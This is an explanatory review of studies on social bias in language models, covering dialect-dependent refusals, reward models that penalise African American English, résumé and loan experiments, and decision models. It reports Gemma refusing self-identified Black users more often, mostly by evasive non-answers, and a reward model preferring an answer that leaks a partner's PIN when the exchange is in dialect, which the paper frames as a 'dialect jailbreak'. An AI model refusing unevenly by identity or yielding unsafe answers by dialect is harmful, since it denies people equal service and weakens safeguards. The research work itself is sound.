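Chatbot users may reveal their background by stating it or by how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two in Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. They asked the models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave no biography but phrased the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the English of Singapore.

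Refusals here include any failure to complete the sentence. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. That gap nearly vanished when the prompt used the dialect but gave no biography. The model cited a rule or an inability to help in only 38 of the 1,743 refusals. In the rest, it did something else, such as asking for the full prompt.

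Haq and Saldías's counts suggest that adding a biography made the model less compliant than usual, and that dialect did not make it more compliant. The softer kind of failure occurred 95 times for plain standard English prompts with no biography, 116 times for African American English prompts, and 630 times for users who said they were Black. Users who said they were White or Singaporean had 848 such failures between them. This reading does not fit the paper's term for the result, "dialect jailbreak", which implies that writing in dialect switched off the model's safety training.

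The difference between stated identities still needs an explanation, since the requests differed by one word. It disadvantages Black users in a way that looks unlike anything in old text. Haq and Saldías attribute it to safety training that reacts to particular words, but they did not test the models before post-training, so this remains a hypothesis. They also represented the dialect with a single invented sentence, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which a native speaker might find as unconvincing as the advertisements that Deas and colleagues' readers picked out.

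When the models did answer, their tone towards the people and subjects in question was slightly more negative if the request was in dialect. The shifts were about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small for a user to notice in any one answer.

### The models that do the marking

Post-training can also introduce new prejudice. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model gives lower scores to text in a certain dialect, it will push the chatbot away from that dialect, even if no one intended it.

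In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one answer that counted as better and one as worse. They used software to convert the prompts and answers into African American English and checked how often each model still preferred the better answer. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the exchange was in standard English, but preferred the answer that gave away the PIN when the exchange was in African American English.

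All 17 reward models also scored the standard English version of an answer higher than the version that software had converted into African American English. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated the software's conversions only middling for naturalness, so the models may have been penalizing awkward writing rather than the dialect. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they were tweets and transcripts with no prompt, and reward models normally score answers to a prompt.

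The evidence is therefore stronger for the fall in accuracy than for a prejudice against the dialect. Even a clear prejudice could have come from the pretraining text, the raters, or both, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models and then train them on raters' judgments.

### Résumé tests and a reversed bias

There is also good evidence that post-training weakens some inherited patterns. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained wrote favorably about the "we" group and unfavorably about others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

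With job applications, the bias has sometimes reversed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest test so far, modelled on résumé experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The researchers created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. Fourteen models acted as hiring managers and answered "yes" or "no" to each applicant separately. Other pairs compared men with women.

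GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave the same answer to both applicants in 94 percent of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White applicant, and in 443 only the Black one. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that economists had found among 108 of the largest American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. The table gives the results for six of the models, in percentage points.

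| Model | Race | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White applicants ahead by 2.12 | Men ahead by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Women ahead by 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black applicants ahead by 1.04 | Women ahead by 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black applicants ahead by 0.67 | Women ahead by 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black applicants ahead by 0.37 | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

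The two smallest gaps in the table, 0.37 and 0.18, are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest racial gap in the study was 3.01 points in favor of Black applicants, in Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unacceptable because an equally qualified person loses out.

Other résumé studies also find that the old direction of bias no longer holds generally, but they don't all find the same new direction. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings of résumés with names to ratings of a résumé without one. One DeepSeek model gave higher ratings only to women, and only for one of the résumés. One version of ChatGPT gave higher ratings only to Black applicants, and only when they were underqualified. A version of Claude gave higher ratings to résumés with Black, Hispanic and White names than to the résumé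 with no name.

### What a reversal says about its origin

Caliskan and colleagues found that ordinary web text linked European American names with pleasant words. A model that had only inherited this link should favour those names or, at best, be indifferent, so something else must have influenced a model that favours Black applicants. Post-training is the obvious candidate, because developers use it to discourage prejudice against women and minorities, and it could easily overshoot. Gao and colleagues propose this explanation and add that later methods may have corrected the overshoot, which would account for the GPT-5.4-mini result.

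The argument is good but has some gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been trained on human feedback, so if post-training explains why its successors differ, companies must have changed how they did it. GPT-3.5-turbo is also the only model in the study's "older generation". Another model from 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, already favoured women in a test by Tamkin and colleagues that year.

The corpus is also full of articles about hiring discrimination, many of which print the names used in these experiments, and newer corpora contain more of these articles. A model might therefore connect "Lakisha" on a résumé with a warning about unfair employers before any post-training. Gadhia and colleagues found that when OLMo 3 had only been pretrained, women made up a larger share of the workers it wrote about than of the American workforce. The direct test would be to give the same résumés to a model before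 and after post-training, but Gao and colleagues did not test any models that had only been pretrained.

If post-training is responsible, it may have outweighed the inherited association without removing it. For example, a corpus might leave a model with a preference of 2 points for White names, and post-training might add 3 points in favour of Black names. An auditor would then measure a preference of 1 point for Black applicants. If post-training added exactly 2 points, the auditor would measure no preference and might conclude that neither influence remained. The checkpoint study by Yahia and colleagues, in which post-training barely changed small models' preferences between stereotyped sentences, is consistent with this explanation.

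A counterweight of this kind would work only where the model recognises the situation. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini were tested both in the résumé study and in the dialect study by Kondapally and colleagues. Both models favoured applicants with Black names, and both rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent than their translations. The tasks differ in many ways, so these results don't prove the point, but they are what one would expect if developers had trained the models to be careful about names on job applications and had never thought about dialect.

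### Models from late 2026

The most recent test concerns decision models, which companies sell for sorting and approving things automatically. These models return a probability for each option rather than a written answer, and other software acts on the most likely one. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six of them in October 2026, including TypeSafe AI's commercial model Jev and open models from Perplexity, Cloudflare and IBM.

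The main test covered 70 decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Five of the six models were significantly more favourable to women than to men. The average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points, and changing a man to a woman altered 1 to 3.5 percent of the final decisions. Nearly all the differences by race favoured the minority group over White people. Havinga also cites two résumé studies, by An and colleagues (2025) and Rozado (2026), that found models favouring women.

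Havinga gave the same models 570 BBQ questions about gender in which the right answer was "unknown". Jev always chose it. The other five sometimes named a person instead, and when they did, they picked the one who fitted the stereotype 59 to 81 percent of the time. So a model can slightly favour women in loan decisions and still rely on gender stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it.

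The makers advise customers to act only on answers above a certain level of confidence. Applying this threshold removed many of the unsupported guesses, but in most of the models that still made some, a larger share of the remaining guesses was stereotyped. For Perplexity's model, the share rose from 81 percent of 43 guesses to all of the 16 that met the threshold. IBM's model named a person in 61 percent of the questions through its decision interface and 9 percent through its ordinary text interface, so much of its guessing came from the product's design.

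Havinga compared several of the decision models with the models their makers had built them from. All six decision models judged it more acceptable to hurt a man than a woman to prevent a disaster such as a pandemic, and the earlier models already had this preference. But Cloudflare's model was more likely than its predecessor to guess that a child was a girl from writing that gave no clue, answering "girl" 85 percent of the time compared with 51 percent. Some of the earlier models had probably been through post-training, so the comparison can't show whether a preference was inherited from text or added by their first developers. Havinga didn't test the earlier models on the 70 decisions about people, so it's unclear at what stage the preference for women in loans and visas arose.
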